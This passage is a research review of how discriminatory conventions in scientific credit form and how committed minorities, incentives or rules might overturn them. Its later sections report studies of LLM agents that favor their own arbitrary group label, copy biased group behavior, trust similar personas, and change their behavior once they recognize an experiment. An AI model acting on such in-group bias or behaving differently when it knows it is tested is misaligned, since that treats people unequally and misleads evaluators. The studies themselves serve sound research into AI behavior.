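More recent data also suggest that status matters. Kusumegi, Acuña and Sano (2025), in *Dissecting the Gender Divide*, studied 19,885 papers published between 2016 and 2021 in the PLOS family of journals. Among people who contributed to investigation and analysis, about 70 percent of men and 65 percent of women were authors, while the rest were only thanked. When a highly cited scientist worked with a little-cited one, the highly cited one was more likely to be an author, whether a man or a woman. The gender gap may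 therefore arise partly because more men are highly cited. Differences in how much people contributed could also explain the gap, because the researchers classified thanked people by keywords such as "help" and "assistance", which don't show how much work someone did.

Credit can also go astray after the coauthors have agreed on how to share it. Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, examined the careers of 613 economists who came up for tenure, a permanent post, at leading American universities. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, so name order says little about who did what. After adjusting for the quality of publications and other factors, they found that each additional paper went with the following increase in the chance of tenure, in percentage points:

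| Additional paper | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Any coauthored paper | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Coauthored only with men | 7.8 | **1.8** |
| Coauthored only with women | 8.4 | 10.4 |

The estimate for women who write with women is imprecise. The data also don't rule out that women contribute less when they work with men. To exclude that possibility, Sarsons and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants saw only the combined quiz score of a man and a woman, then predicted how each would do on later quizzes. They expected the woman to do worse on topics associated with men. This supports the view that evaluators give women too little credit, but it suggests the cause is stereotypes about ability, a form of statistical discrimination, rather than a convention about demands.

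Two newer studies of how other scientists receive papers are harder to connect to bargaining. In *Navigating Gender Disparities in Communication Research Leadership* (2025), men's solo papers averaged 3.49 citations and women's 3.36, while papers by three men averaged 5.32 and those by three women 4.12. There was no significant difference for teams of more than five. Coauthors can't have caused the gap in solo papers, so differences in topic or in readers' attitudes more likely explain it. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) reports that gender gaps in journal placement narrow as papers become more novel, and that they narrow faster for solo papers than for coauthored ones. This is consistent with evaluators being unsure whom to credit for joint work. But a journal accepts or rejects the whole paper, so the result doesn't show how coauthors divide credit, and solo and joint papers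 may also differ in topic.

### Who works with whom

Rubin and O'Connor cite several older studies in which women collaborated less than men and more often with other women. In the tenure study, women economists also coauthored more often with women, but they had written about as many joint papers as men. On average, about 28 percent of the women's coauthors were women, compared with 9 percent of the men's. (Sarsons and colleagues label these figures as numbers of coauthors, but they appear to be proportions because the reported spread is too small for whole-number counts.)

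Withdrawal from unfair partners could explain this, but so could shared research fields or the tendency of junior women to work with other junior scientists. Rubin and O'Connor accept that people may simply feel drawn to others like themselves.

A survey makes the withdrawal explanation less likely for economists. Sarsons and colleagues asked 389 economists how much a coauthored paper in a top journal would raise their chance of tenure, supposing that a solo one raised it by 15 percent. Men answered 12.1 percent on average and women 12.2. Women apparently didn't know that joint work would improve their chances less than men's, and most scientists face a tenure decision too late for it to guide their choice of coauthors. Unfair treatment by coauthors is easier to notice. Researchers could test the withdrawal explanation more directly by following scientists over time to see whether those who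 get too little credit on one paper then change coauthors.

### Paying for mixed teams

Schneider and colleagues considered several ways to bring separated groups back together. In their framework, recruiting more minority scientists doesn't change an established convention. Newcomers meet majority members who demand 6, so they learn to ask for 4 and later to avoid those members. The convention could change only if enough people refused to adapt.

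Funders could also pay for time that scientists may use only for mixed projects, for example by releasing them from teaching. This would produce more mixed teams, but minority members would accept 4, because refusing an unfair project would leave them with no extra project at all.

In simulations, Schneider and colleagues multiplied the credit for mixed teams by a factor π, as larger grants might do by paying for more publications. A fair project within the minority still paid 5:

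| π | Each author's credit in a fair mixed team | Credit in an unfair mixed team (minority, majority) | Would a minority member leave a fair own-group project for the unfair team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4, 6 | no |
| 1.125 | 5.6 | 4.5, 6.75 | no |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 6, 9 | **yes** |

As π rose, segregation fell, and eventually scientists worked with the other group more often than they would have by chance. The share of mixed collaborations in which a majority member demanded 6 rose only slightly, but the number of such collaborations rose steeply because there were many more mixed teams. The bonus brought minority members into contact with majority members who already demanded too much, and made it worthwhile to stay with them.

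When the simulation began with a partly segregated field and more people already following the unfair convention, the share of unfair collaborations also rose. Schneider and colleagues consider this starting point more realistic because funders usually introduce such programs where there is already a problem.

A small bonus did better than a large one on the share of unfair collaborations, which fell at π = 1.125, though their number still rose. At that level, minority members ranked fair mixed teams above their own group and unfair ones below it, so they dropped partners who demanded 6. This ranking holds for any π between 1 and 1.25 under a 60–40 convention, and up to about 1.67 under a 70–30 convention. A small bonus helps only if some majority members offer equal terms. If all of them demand the larger share, it produces no lasting mixed teams, and a large bonus produces only unfair ones.

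Minority members do gain from a large bonus in absolute terms. At π = 1.5, a minority member who moves from a fair own-group project to an unfair mixed one gets 6 instead of 5. But the majority partner goes from 5 to 9, and the two may later compete for the same jobs and grants. When the program ends, the groups are likely to separate again, but the majority keeps the prestige it gained. Rubin and O'Connor mention, but did not model, the possibility that a small minority might bargain for better terms if many majority members needed its members to qualify for the bonus.

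Doing nothing is also risky, because subjects can lose prestige when people associate them with women, as Schneider and colleagues describe. Home economics was once a major source of academic jobs for women scientists in the United States, but its funding and faculty declined in the mid-twentieth century even though student numbers grew modestly. In the model, if the credit for a project within the minority falls from 10 to below 8, an equal share is worth less than 4, so minority members accept unfair mixed teams without any bonus.

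Schneider and colleagues suggest combining incentives with better standards for awarding credit. There is some encouraging evidence from sociology, where authors are listed by contribution. Sarsons and colleagues found no penalty there for women who coauthored, and being first author helped men and women equally. But Inside Higher Ed reports that the sample was small in an early version of the study, and sociology also has more women than economics. The PLOS journals have recorded each author's tasks in a standard format since 2016, and Kusumegi and colleagues still found a gender gap in papers published under that system. The format covers only people named as authors, so it can't help someone whose team leaves them off the paper.

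## Dislodging a discriminatory convention

Large bonuses for mixed research teams bring scientists together without changing what they demand of each other. A discriminatory convention ends only when many people change their demands at about the same time, and those who change first usually end up worse off.

### What it costs to refuse

Suppose greens ask yellows for 70 and yellows ask greens for 30. A yellow who asks for 50 instead gets nothing, and so gives up 30 at each failed meeting. If greens come to accept equal shares, the yellow gains an extra 20 at each later meeting. After ten failed meetings, the yellow therefore needs fifteen successful ones to recover the 300 lost.

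The yellow may also not be around long enough to benefit. Let δ be the chance that there will be another meeting after the present one, and $n$ the number of meetings that fail before greens adapt. Refusing pays on average if

$$20\,\delta^n > 30\,(1-\delta^n), \qquad \text{that is, if } \delta^n > 3/5.$$

If each meeting has a 5 percent chance of being the last, greens have to adapt within nine meetings.

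One yellow can't make the greens adapt. A green does better by asking for 50 only when more than 2/7 of the yellows it remembers asked for 50, so about 29 percent of yellows have to refuse by asking for 50 if greens meet them all equally often. When every yellow refuses, a green with a memory of 20 switches after six meetings, and each yellow makes up the loss in nine more. When 40 percent refuse, greens need about 15 meetings to switch, and the refusers need about 23 more to make up the loss. Yellows who keep asking for 30 lose nothing, and they can ask for 50 as soon as the greens have changed, so each yellow would rather leave the refusing to others. Refusing leaves a yellow better off only if enough others join in or someone else bears the loss.

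### A committed quarter

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people it takes to overturn a convention when their commitment is guaranteed. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met a random partner and both typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own and their partners' choices, and didn't know how large their group was.

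Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who used a different name whatever the others did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups with 25 percent or more, most members adopted it. Adoption ranged from 72 to 100 percent with 25 to 27 percent confederates, and was complete with 31 percent. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, only the group with the extra confederate switched to the new name.

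A quarter is enough even though someone who only wants to match should use whichever name is more common. Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people respond to their last dozen or so encounters. If a quarter of partners use the new name, it will by chance make up most of a person's last 12 encounters about 1.4 percent of the time. Those few people switch, which makes the new name more common for everyone else. In simulations of large populations with a memory of 12, the tipping point was 24.3 percent. It was lower with shorter memories, and Centola and colleagues don't expect it to be 25 percent everywhere.

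### When everyone would gain from a change

Groups can also keep a norm that all their members would be better off without. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied this with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each period, students met a random partner and both chose one of two colors. At first, everyone earned more from the old color. Over time, a random process changed people's payoffs one by one, until everyone earned more from the new color. Partners who chose different colors both lost money. Each lost more when more people were choosing the other color, so the first people to switch lost the most.

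Let $b$ be the benefit of the new color, $p$ the maximum penalty and $f$ the share of the group that has already switched. If the penalty rises in proportion to the share of people choosing the other color, someone who picks the new color expects to lose $p(1-f)^2$, and someone who picks the old one expects to lose $pf^2$. The new color is then the better choice when

$$f > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{2p}.$$

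People may switch before the tipping threshold is reached if they think it will speed up the change. In the model, when the threshold is 43 percent, someone will go first only if they expect to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. With a threshold of 30 percent, one and a half rounds are enough.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | **0 of 6** |
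| Larger benefit | 30% | **6 of 6** |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | **5 of 6** |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

When members could set the penalty, they raised it over time, especially after losing money to mismatches, which made the old norm harder to leave. The poll helped even though everyone already knew how preferences would shift. People seem to have lacked a sign that others were ready to act. Faster feedback reduced the number of attempts to switch, probably because the first switchers quickly saw that most people were still conforming. Six groups per condition are too few to rank the more successful interventions.

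Most of the people who first abandoned the old color would have earned more if everyone had kept it throughout, even in groups that eventually changed. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity.

### The people who would lose

Neither experiment involved anyone with a lasting stake in the old convention. In the naming experiment, both names paid the same, and in the color experiment, everyone eventually earned more under the new norm. By contrast, a move from 70/30 to equal shares costs each green 20 at every later meeting with a yellow. Andreoni and colleagues leave conflicts of interest to later research.

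Overturning a discriminatory convention takes fewer people than overturning a naming convention if greens respond only to the past. Someone who wants to match needs to meet the new name in more than half of recent encounters, while greens do better by asking for 50 once 2/7 of yellows refuse. However, a green who understands what the refusers want may hold out until they give up.

Suppose 40 percent of yellows refuse to accept 30. A green who keeps asking for 70 averages 42, compared with 50 for giving in, and so loses 8 per meeting by holding out. If the refusal collapses, the green gets 20 more per meeting than under equal sharing, so four meetings make up for the losses of ten. Yellows who refuse lose 30 per meeting, and if they win equal sharing, they need fifteen meetings to make up for ten. If all yellows refuse, a green who holds out loses 50 per meeting, which is more than the 30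 a yellow loses by refusing. Greens can therefore hold out longer against a partial refusal like this one, but yellows have the advantage if they all refuse.

The committed people in the naming experiment were confederates following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that a quarter of a disadvantaged group would commit to a new convention voluntarily.

### Committed minorities among AI agents

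Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar naming game with LLM agents. In these programs, a large language model chooses an action on the basis of a prompt and a record of past events. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each population consisted of copies of one model whose records contained only one name, either M or Q. The researchers then added agents that always used the other name, and looked for the smallest number that overturned the convention:

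| Model | Population | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | **0** |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any pressure. Agents of all four models chose the two names about equally often when they had no record, so a test of single agents would have missed this bias toward M. The bias came from how the agents reacted to mixed experience. After two mismatches, a Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85 percent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Two conventions can therefore reward agents equally and still differ greatly in how hard they are to remove. The lowest figures are the least certain, because those for Llama 3 come from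 only three runs each.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found a similar spread among twelve smaller models. Each population had 24 agents and ten possible names, and the committed minorities ranged from 10 to 40 percent. In two models, a minority of 20 percent was enough to overturn the convention. Five models needed 30 or 40 percent, and in two others the convention survived every minority tested. Two models formed no convention at all, and Bin Tareaf didn't run the test on the twelfth.

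Bin Tareaf points out that no model's threshold was in the human range of 21 to 25 percent, but for the two models at 20 percent, the difference is about one agent. The conventions that never fell are harder to interpret, because the agents seem to share a preference for certain names, which could keep a convention in place without any pressure to conform. When agents saw the list of names in the same order, several models agreed on the first name on the list at once. When each agent saw a different order, most still settled on a common name, but took longer.

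All the models in the benchmark can run on a single consumer graphics card, and those that Ashery and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024. The thresholds may be quite different for the strongest current models. As in the human naming experiment, no agent gained by keeping the old name.

### AI agents that carry the cost

An AI agent doesn't need its share to live on, so it could refuse unfair terms that a person has to accept. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) explored this idea in simulations of the ultimatum game. One player offers another a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. In the model, 100 simulated people offer either 50 or 10 percent, and 100 others either accept any offer or refuse offers of 10 percent. People copy successful members of their own group, including AI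 agents, whose strategies never change.

AI receivers that refused low offers spread fairness much more effectively than AI proposers that always offered half. A strict receiver makes low offers fail. A generous AI proposer makes the same offer even to people who would accept anything, so they have no reason to become stricter and other proposers can keep exploiting them. The 30-50-70 game has a similar asymmetry. A minority of yellows can change greens' demands by refusing, but yellows only do better by asking for more once most greens ask for 50.

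This ranking is more trustworthy than the published numbers of agents. Song and colleagues report that about 58 strict AI receivers are enough when people almost always copy whoever earns more. That is hard to reconcile with the payoffs. With 58 strict receivers and 100 people who accept anything, a low offer earns its proposer 57 percent of the pie on average, compared with 50 percent for a fair one. By the model's formulas, fair offers earn more than low ones only when there are more than 80 strict AI receivers.

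Song and colleagues also tested AI proposers that offer half only to receivers who would refuse less. They report that about eight of these proposers are enough, but by the same formulas, receivers gain by refusing less than half only when there are more than 25. The simulations also assume that the AI always has accurate information about what a receiver will accept. Using such agents against a discriminatory convention could backfire, because the people who have learned to accept little are mostly in the disadvantaged group, and the AI would make them low offers until they learned to refuse.

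Under the 70/30 rule, each time an AI agent bargaining for a yellow refuses, the green loses 70 and the yellow loses 30, unless the AI's operator compensates them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits the cost of deploying AI.

### Hiding tags and enforcing equal shares

People can't follow a rule about greens and yellows if they can't tell the two apart. In Nautilus' *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor says the process would stop if people no longer recognized social groups, but expecting this may be hopeless. Group membership may not need to be completely hidden, since occasional mistakes about it were enough in Bruner's simulations. Tags are also easier to hide where software handles the contact. For example, it can remove model names from messages between AI agents.

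Once a convention exists, the effect of hiding tags depends on whom people have dealt with before. Suppose half of everyone's bargains were with their own color, on equal terms. A green who can no longer tell the colors apart remembers as many demands for 30 as for 50, and does best by asking everyone for 50. Yellows remember demands for 70 and 50, so they ask everyone for 30 at first, but they switch to 50 after the greens do. But if more than 5/7 of greens' bargains were with yellows, greens do best by asking everyone for 70. Yellows then continue to ask for 30, and hiding the colors changes little. People may also find another tag, as often happened in Watkins and Smead's simulations.

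O'Connor favors explicit rules for particular cases of inequity. Suppose a law fines greens who ask yellows for 70. As long as yellows ask for 30, a demand for 70 brings greens 20 more than a demand for 50, so the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 20 to deter them. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than 200.

The law might not have to last forever. Once yellows have encountered enough demands for 50, they ask for 50 too, and a green who asks for 70 will usually get nothing. But if the law lapses while fewer than 2/7 of yellows are asking for 50, greens do best by asking for 70 again.

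An equal-split rule can also reduce contact. A green who could earn 55 elsewhere will deal with a yellow at 70/30 but not at 50/50, so the yellow may lose the deal. The experiments described here didn't test enforced equal shares directly, but some groups in the color experiment raised their own penalties, which suggests that letting a group enforce its own norms is risky.

### Better fallbacks, joint refusal and different contact

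Yellows lose less by refusing when they have a better outside option. If a yellow gets 20 when a bargain fails, they lose 10 instead of 30 each time they refuse, and need only five successful meetings to make up for ten failed ones. An outside option worth more than 30 would end the convention outright, and a smaller one would still help yellows when new conventions form, as O'Connor and Bruner found.

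The benefit is less clear if everyone gets the same support, because each yellow who refuses loses less but more yellows have to refuse. When greens also have 20 to fall back on, they lose less when a bargain fails, so they switch to 50 only when more than 40 percent of yellows refuse, instead of 29 percent.

Joint refusal addresses the problem of numbers directly. If a strike fund pays yellows 30 for every failed bargain, refusing costs them nothing. If all yellows refuse and greens switch after six meetings, the fund pays out 180 per yellow, which each yellow can repay from the gains of nine later meetings. The fund runs out if greens wait longer than it can pay. A poll could help a disadvantaged group see that its members are ready to act, as it did in the color experiment. Rewards for the earliest switchers were less reliable in that experiment, because they produced pioneers every time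 but only half of the groups followed them. Hwang and colleagues showed that even a well-organized effort can be hard for a large group if its members decide independently.

Pressure to change can also provoke resistance. A threshold model of environmental norms, *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), suggests that the same intervention can start rapid change, do little or cause a backlash, depending on people's preferences and the cost of the new behavior. Change is more likely when many people dislike being better off than others, and less likely when many mainly dislike being worse off. By that logic, greens who feel uneasy about their larger share might give in early, while those who compare themselves only with better-off greens might resist.

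Changing who meets whom can make a small group of refusers more effective. Ten refusers among 50 yellows are too few to influence greens who meet all yellows equally often. But if half of the greens deal only with these ten and 15 other yellows, those greens are refused 40 percent of the time and switch to asking for 50. The 15 other yellows soon ask for 50 as well.

Equal sharing has a good chance of spreading when the two halves of the population mix again. Greens from the unequal half need about 12 bargains to meet the six refusals that would change their demand. Yellows from the equal half need about 18 to meet the nine demands for 70 that would push them back to 30. This assumes that the refusers can choose where to concentrate and can bear the losses from refusing. If no one refuses, more contact only produces more 70/30 bargains.

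### Why inequity may return

O'Connor doesn't expect any of these measures to end inequity permanently, and argues in an interview about *The Origins of Unfairness* that "ultimately righting" it is the wrong goal, because ordinary learning between groups keeps pushing societies toward unfair conventions. A group that gained from an earlier convention may also have more power when the next one forms.

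In the 30-50-70 game, equal sharing is harder to upset than a discriminatory convention, and the models don't imply that discrimination will return once equal sharing has replaced it. The larger risk is that new discriminatory conventions will form when there is something new to divide. If five new issues each had an independent 60 percent chance of ending in equal sharing, about the rate in Bruner's simulations with equal groups, all five would end that way only about 8 percent of the time.

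How often this happens in practice depends on people's initial expectations. Later versions of the class model rarely produced discriminatory conventions from neutral conditions, but a society that has just given up an unequal convention doesn't start from neutral expectations. In the color-card experiment in Sydney, the advantaged color usually kept its advantage even after the game changed.

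## AI agents with arbitrary group labels

The LLM agents in the naming games were not divided into groups. Several studies from 2026 gave LLM agents arbitrary group labels and tested whether they favored agents with the same label. Most of these studies build on a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues, in which people sorted into meaningless groups gave more to members of their own group.

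### Trust between labeled agents

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) put 20 agents in a simulated community and labeled half of them Kappa and half Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met a random partner and could compliment the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, gossip or criticize. Each agent's trust score for every other agent started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. A compliment raised the two agents' trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral response left it unchanged. Lee used six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran each condition 20 times per model.

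Agents trusted both groups about equally when the prompts hid the partner's label, but when the prompts showed it, agents of all six models came to trust their own group more, by between 0.014 and 0.100. They gave more compliments or cooperation to their own group and more neutral responses to the other, but did not criticize or gossip more than when the label was hidden. In one example, an agent with the same trust score for two partners complimented the one from its own group and politely greeted the one from the other group. An auditor who only counted compliments and criticisms, without recording which group received them, would miss this bias.

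Lee describes the trust gap as compounding over time, but adding up the effects of individual meetings is enough to explain it. In 500 turns, each pair of agents met only 2.6 times on average. With Qwen3, the most biased model, a meeting within a group raised trust by 0.054 more than a meeting between groups. Over 2.6 meetings this adds up to 0.14. The observed gap was smaller, at 0.10, partly because scores cannot exceed 1. The agents' actions are therefore better evidence of bias than their trust scores. Qwen3 agents cooperated with their own group 16 percentage points more often than with the other group.

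Rationing cooperation and alliance offers did not increase the trust gap in any model, although psychologists have found that competition for resources can increase hostility between human groups. Rationing also left the agents with fewer favors to give, so this is a weak test of whether competition has that effect.

### The effect of the label and the effect of history

Lee's agents saw labels from the first turn, so their choices could reflect both the label and what had happened since. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated these two influences in about 4,400 small societies, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

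Each society usually had eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent had a log of what it had given and received, which also listed everyone's group. Each agent then made a series of one-time choices between two candidates, one from each group. Chen measured favoritism as the points an agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other, which could range from −10 to 10.

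The **label effect** is how much favoritism rises when agents without a history see the candidates' labels. The **history effect** is the further rise when agents also see the log of the ten rounds.

Chen measured both effects in two versions of the task. In the first, agents had to give away all ten points, so they gave up nothing by favoring one candidate. According to Chen, every earlier study of arbitrary groups among LLM agents that used one-time allocations had this feature, including a second 2026 study by Lee, which found human-like favoritism. In the second version, agents could keep points for themselves.

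| Model | Label effect, giving is free | Label effect, giving is costly | History effect, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when giving was free. The median label effect among those 12 fell from between 6 and 7 points to about 2 when giving was costly. With costly giving, the history effect reached about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 models. The history effect grew with the number of rounds played in most models, although Terra was close to its maximum after two rounds.

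The history effect also extended to strangers. Chen added a line to the log saying that two labeled agents had just joined and not yet met anyone. Agents running on 13 OpenAI models favored the newcomer with their own label more when they had a history. For GPT-4.1 mini agents, history added about 3.5 points of favoritism toward strangers, almost as much as it added toward agents they had already played with.

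These scores reflect both favoritism and generosity. An agent that keeps eight points and gives two to its own group scores 2, while one that gives its group all ten scores 10, even though both give the other group nothing. Agents kept 3.4 to 8.7 points on average without a history, but most models kept fewer than three with one. Some of the fall in the label effect and some of the rise in the history effect therefore come from how much agents gave away rather than how they divided it.

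In one set of trials without a history, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. Chen describes them as dividing the remaining six points almost evenly, but these figures imply that their own group got about 4.3 of those points. The label still affected the division, though less than the free version of the task suggests.

### Copying what the group does

To find out which parts of the history mattered, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with scripted ones. In one script, each group favored itself; in another, everyone divided points equally; in a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. A fourth tested group behavior against individual behavior. Each group favored itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy toward the agent, while the candidate from the other group had been generous.

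The table reports favoritism after each script when giving was costly. The prompts hid the candidates' labels when the agents chose, but the agents could look up their names and groups in the log.

| Model | Groups favored themselves | Everyone shared equally | Own group favored the other | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
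| GPT-6 Astra | **5.61** | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | **0.83** | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

For every model, favoritism was small after equal sharing and negative after the reversed script. Chen concludes that the agents copy the group behavior they have observed and have no fixed loyalty to their group.

Live play can hide a model's tendency to favor its own group. In live games, GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and it showed almost no favoritism afterward. But every Astra agent opened with an equal split, so the agents saw only equal splits. After a scripted history in which each group favored itself, Astra gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. Mixing Astra with models that favor their own group could therefore bring out favoritism that doesn't appear in a population of only Astra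 agents.

Claude Opus 5.5 also shared equally in live play, but it copied some biases more than others. It gave outsiders 3.2 points more after seeing its own group favor outsiders, but favored its own group by only 0.8 points after seeing each group favor itself. Two models that both share equally in live play can therefore react very differently to a biased population.

Either copying or reciprocity could explain these scores. When each group favors itself, members of the agent's own group have been generous to the agent, so an agent that repays generosity would favor them. Most of Astra's scores fit reciprocity. Astra favored its group by 5.0 points when the log showed only what others had done, but by only 0.2 when the log showed only Astra's own past choices. In the fourth script, where repaying generosity conflicts with following the group's example, Astra strongly favored the generous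 outsider.

Repayment can't explain all of the favoritism, though. GPT-4.1 favored its group by 5.4 points after seeing only its own past choices, which contain no gifts to repay. The strangers hadn't given anyone anything either. A choice between labeled strangers after the reversed script would be a good way to distinguish the two explanations.

Results from the fourth script also differed by model capability. Eleven of the OpenAI models favored the generous outsider, while the four smallest favored the stingy member of their own group. Visible labels shifted some models toward favoring their own group. GPT-4.1 went from favoring the outsider by 1.6 points to favoring its own group by 0.5.

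Chen also had two members of an agent's own group mistreat it for five rounds while the others went along. On 14 of 15 models, a public reprimand by the rest of the group then restored the agent's stated attachment to the group better than an apology or the return of the points. This fits the copying account, because a reprimand shows what the group approves of. Chen also expected agents to favor their group more after one member won a prize and shared it with everyone, but they didn't. Chen's explanation is that agents infer a norm from repeated behavior, while a single act affects only the reputation of the member who did it.

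### Bias that survives hidden labels

In Chen's experiments, agents with a history often kept favoring their own group when the labels disappeared. The agents could still recognize each candidate by name, so this does not necessarily show a lasting attachment to the group.

Chen gave the same candidates new names and left the log unchanged. When the labels were hidden, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. When the labels were visible, changing the names made no difference in 11 models. An agent thus needs either a familiar name or a visible label to apply what it has seen in the log.

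Chen's result is compatible with Lee's, although Chen presents it as a correction. In Lee's experiment, agents that never saw their partners' labels developed no bias. The bias that audits could miss there was in who received which action. In Chen's experiment, the labels disappeared only after the agents had learned who belonged to which group. Hiding labels from the start should therefore prevent favoritism better than hiding them later. If agents already have a history, software would have to replace their names as well.

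Hiding group membership also reduces bias when groups are based on similarity. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed personas and had two other agents suggest answers to a question. Agents accepted wrong answers more often from those with personas similar to their own. Removing the persona descriptions largely eliminated the difference. Unlike the arbitrary labels Kappa and Tilon, however, a persona may indicate what another agent knows.

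### How biased reading can divide a population

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents whose group bias affects how they interpret messages. The agents are simple mathematical learners, not language models. Each has opinions on a set of yes-or-no issues and an estimate of how much it can trust every other agent.

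At each step, one agent tells another its opinion on one issue. The listener trusts the speaker more if they agree and less if they disagree. It also moves toward the opinions of speakers it trusts and away from those of speakers it distrusts. Write $h$ for how strongly the listener agrees with the message, with negative values for disagreement. A biased listener replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + b \ \text{ for a speaker from its own group}, \qquad h' = h - b \ \text{ for a speaker from the other group}.$$

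Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and the listener mildly agrees with a message ($h = 0.3$). If the speaker belongs to the other group, $h'$ is −0.2, so the listener trusts the speaker less despite agreeing. If the listener mildly disagrees with a speaker from its own group ($h = -0.3$), $h'$ is 0.2, so the listener trusts the speaker more despite disagreeing.

Caticha and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents with two arbitrary labels, varying $b$ and the share of biased agents. The populations ended in four kinds of state:

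| Bias | Trust | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or rare | Two hostile camps unrelated to the labels | Follow the camps |
| For the own group, in nearly all agents | Follows the labels | **Follow the labels** |
| For the own group, strong but with many unbiased agents | Follows the labels | **Don't follow the labels** |
| For the other group, common | Agents trust the other group and distrust their own | No consistent camps |

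Even without group bias, the population splits in two because agreement and trust reinforce each other. With group bias, the split can follow the labels. In the third state, unbiased agents maintain a division of opinion unrelated to the labels, while biased agents trust their own group whatever its members think. This state persisted when the simulation ran 2,000 times longer.

A moderate bias is enough. At 0.5, a listener with no opinion on an issue would treat a message from its own group as 69 percent likely to be right, and one from the other group as 31 percent likely. When the agents discussed 100 issues instead of five, opinions followed the labels over a much wider range of biases.

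Caticha and colleagues tested only part of this on a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In one experiment, the model judged a question about invented historical records and then received an opinion from an analyst with a known track record. The model's judgment moved in the predicted direction in 94.7 percent of 550 measurements. In the other, the model rated how sound another agent's judgment was before and after a new message. Its rating moved in the predicted direction in 86 percent of 712 measurements.

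These experiments support the rules for updating opinions and trust, at least for this model. But they included no group labels, so they don't show whether language models read messages with the assumed bias, or how strong that bias would be. They also didn't test whether populations of language models reach the four states.

Some researchers argue that testing agents one at a time can't reveal which state a population will reach. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) supports the general point with real language models. It reports that interaction can magnify, create or overturn individual biases, depending on group size.

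### Do the agents recognize the experiment?

Language models' training data includes accounts of Tajfel's experiments, so the models may produce favoritism by reproducing the expected result. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argue that apparently emergent behavior in LLM societies can't be distinguished from this kind of leakage.

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examined 576 simulations of social behavior with LLM agents. Six leading models that were shown the instructions identified what the experiment was about in 65 percent of cases. None of the bargaining and dictator game studies that could be assessed met the paper's standard of keeping agents unaware of the experiment's purpose. Of all the studies, 91 percent violated at least one of the paper's six standards, which also cover problems such as inadequate memory and leading instructions. When the researchers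 repeated five experiments with better controls, the reported effects often vanished or reversed.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can act on its knowledge of an experiment, and not only name the experiment when asked. The open model gpt-oss-120B never followed a group that gave an obviously wrong answer when the prompt called the task routine, but it followed the group 83 percent of the time when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment behind the task.

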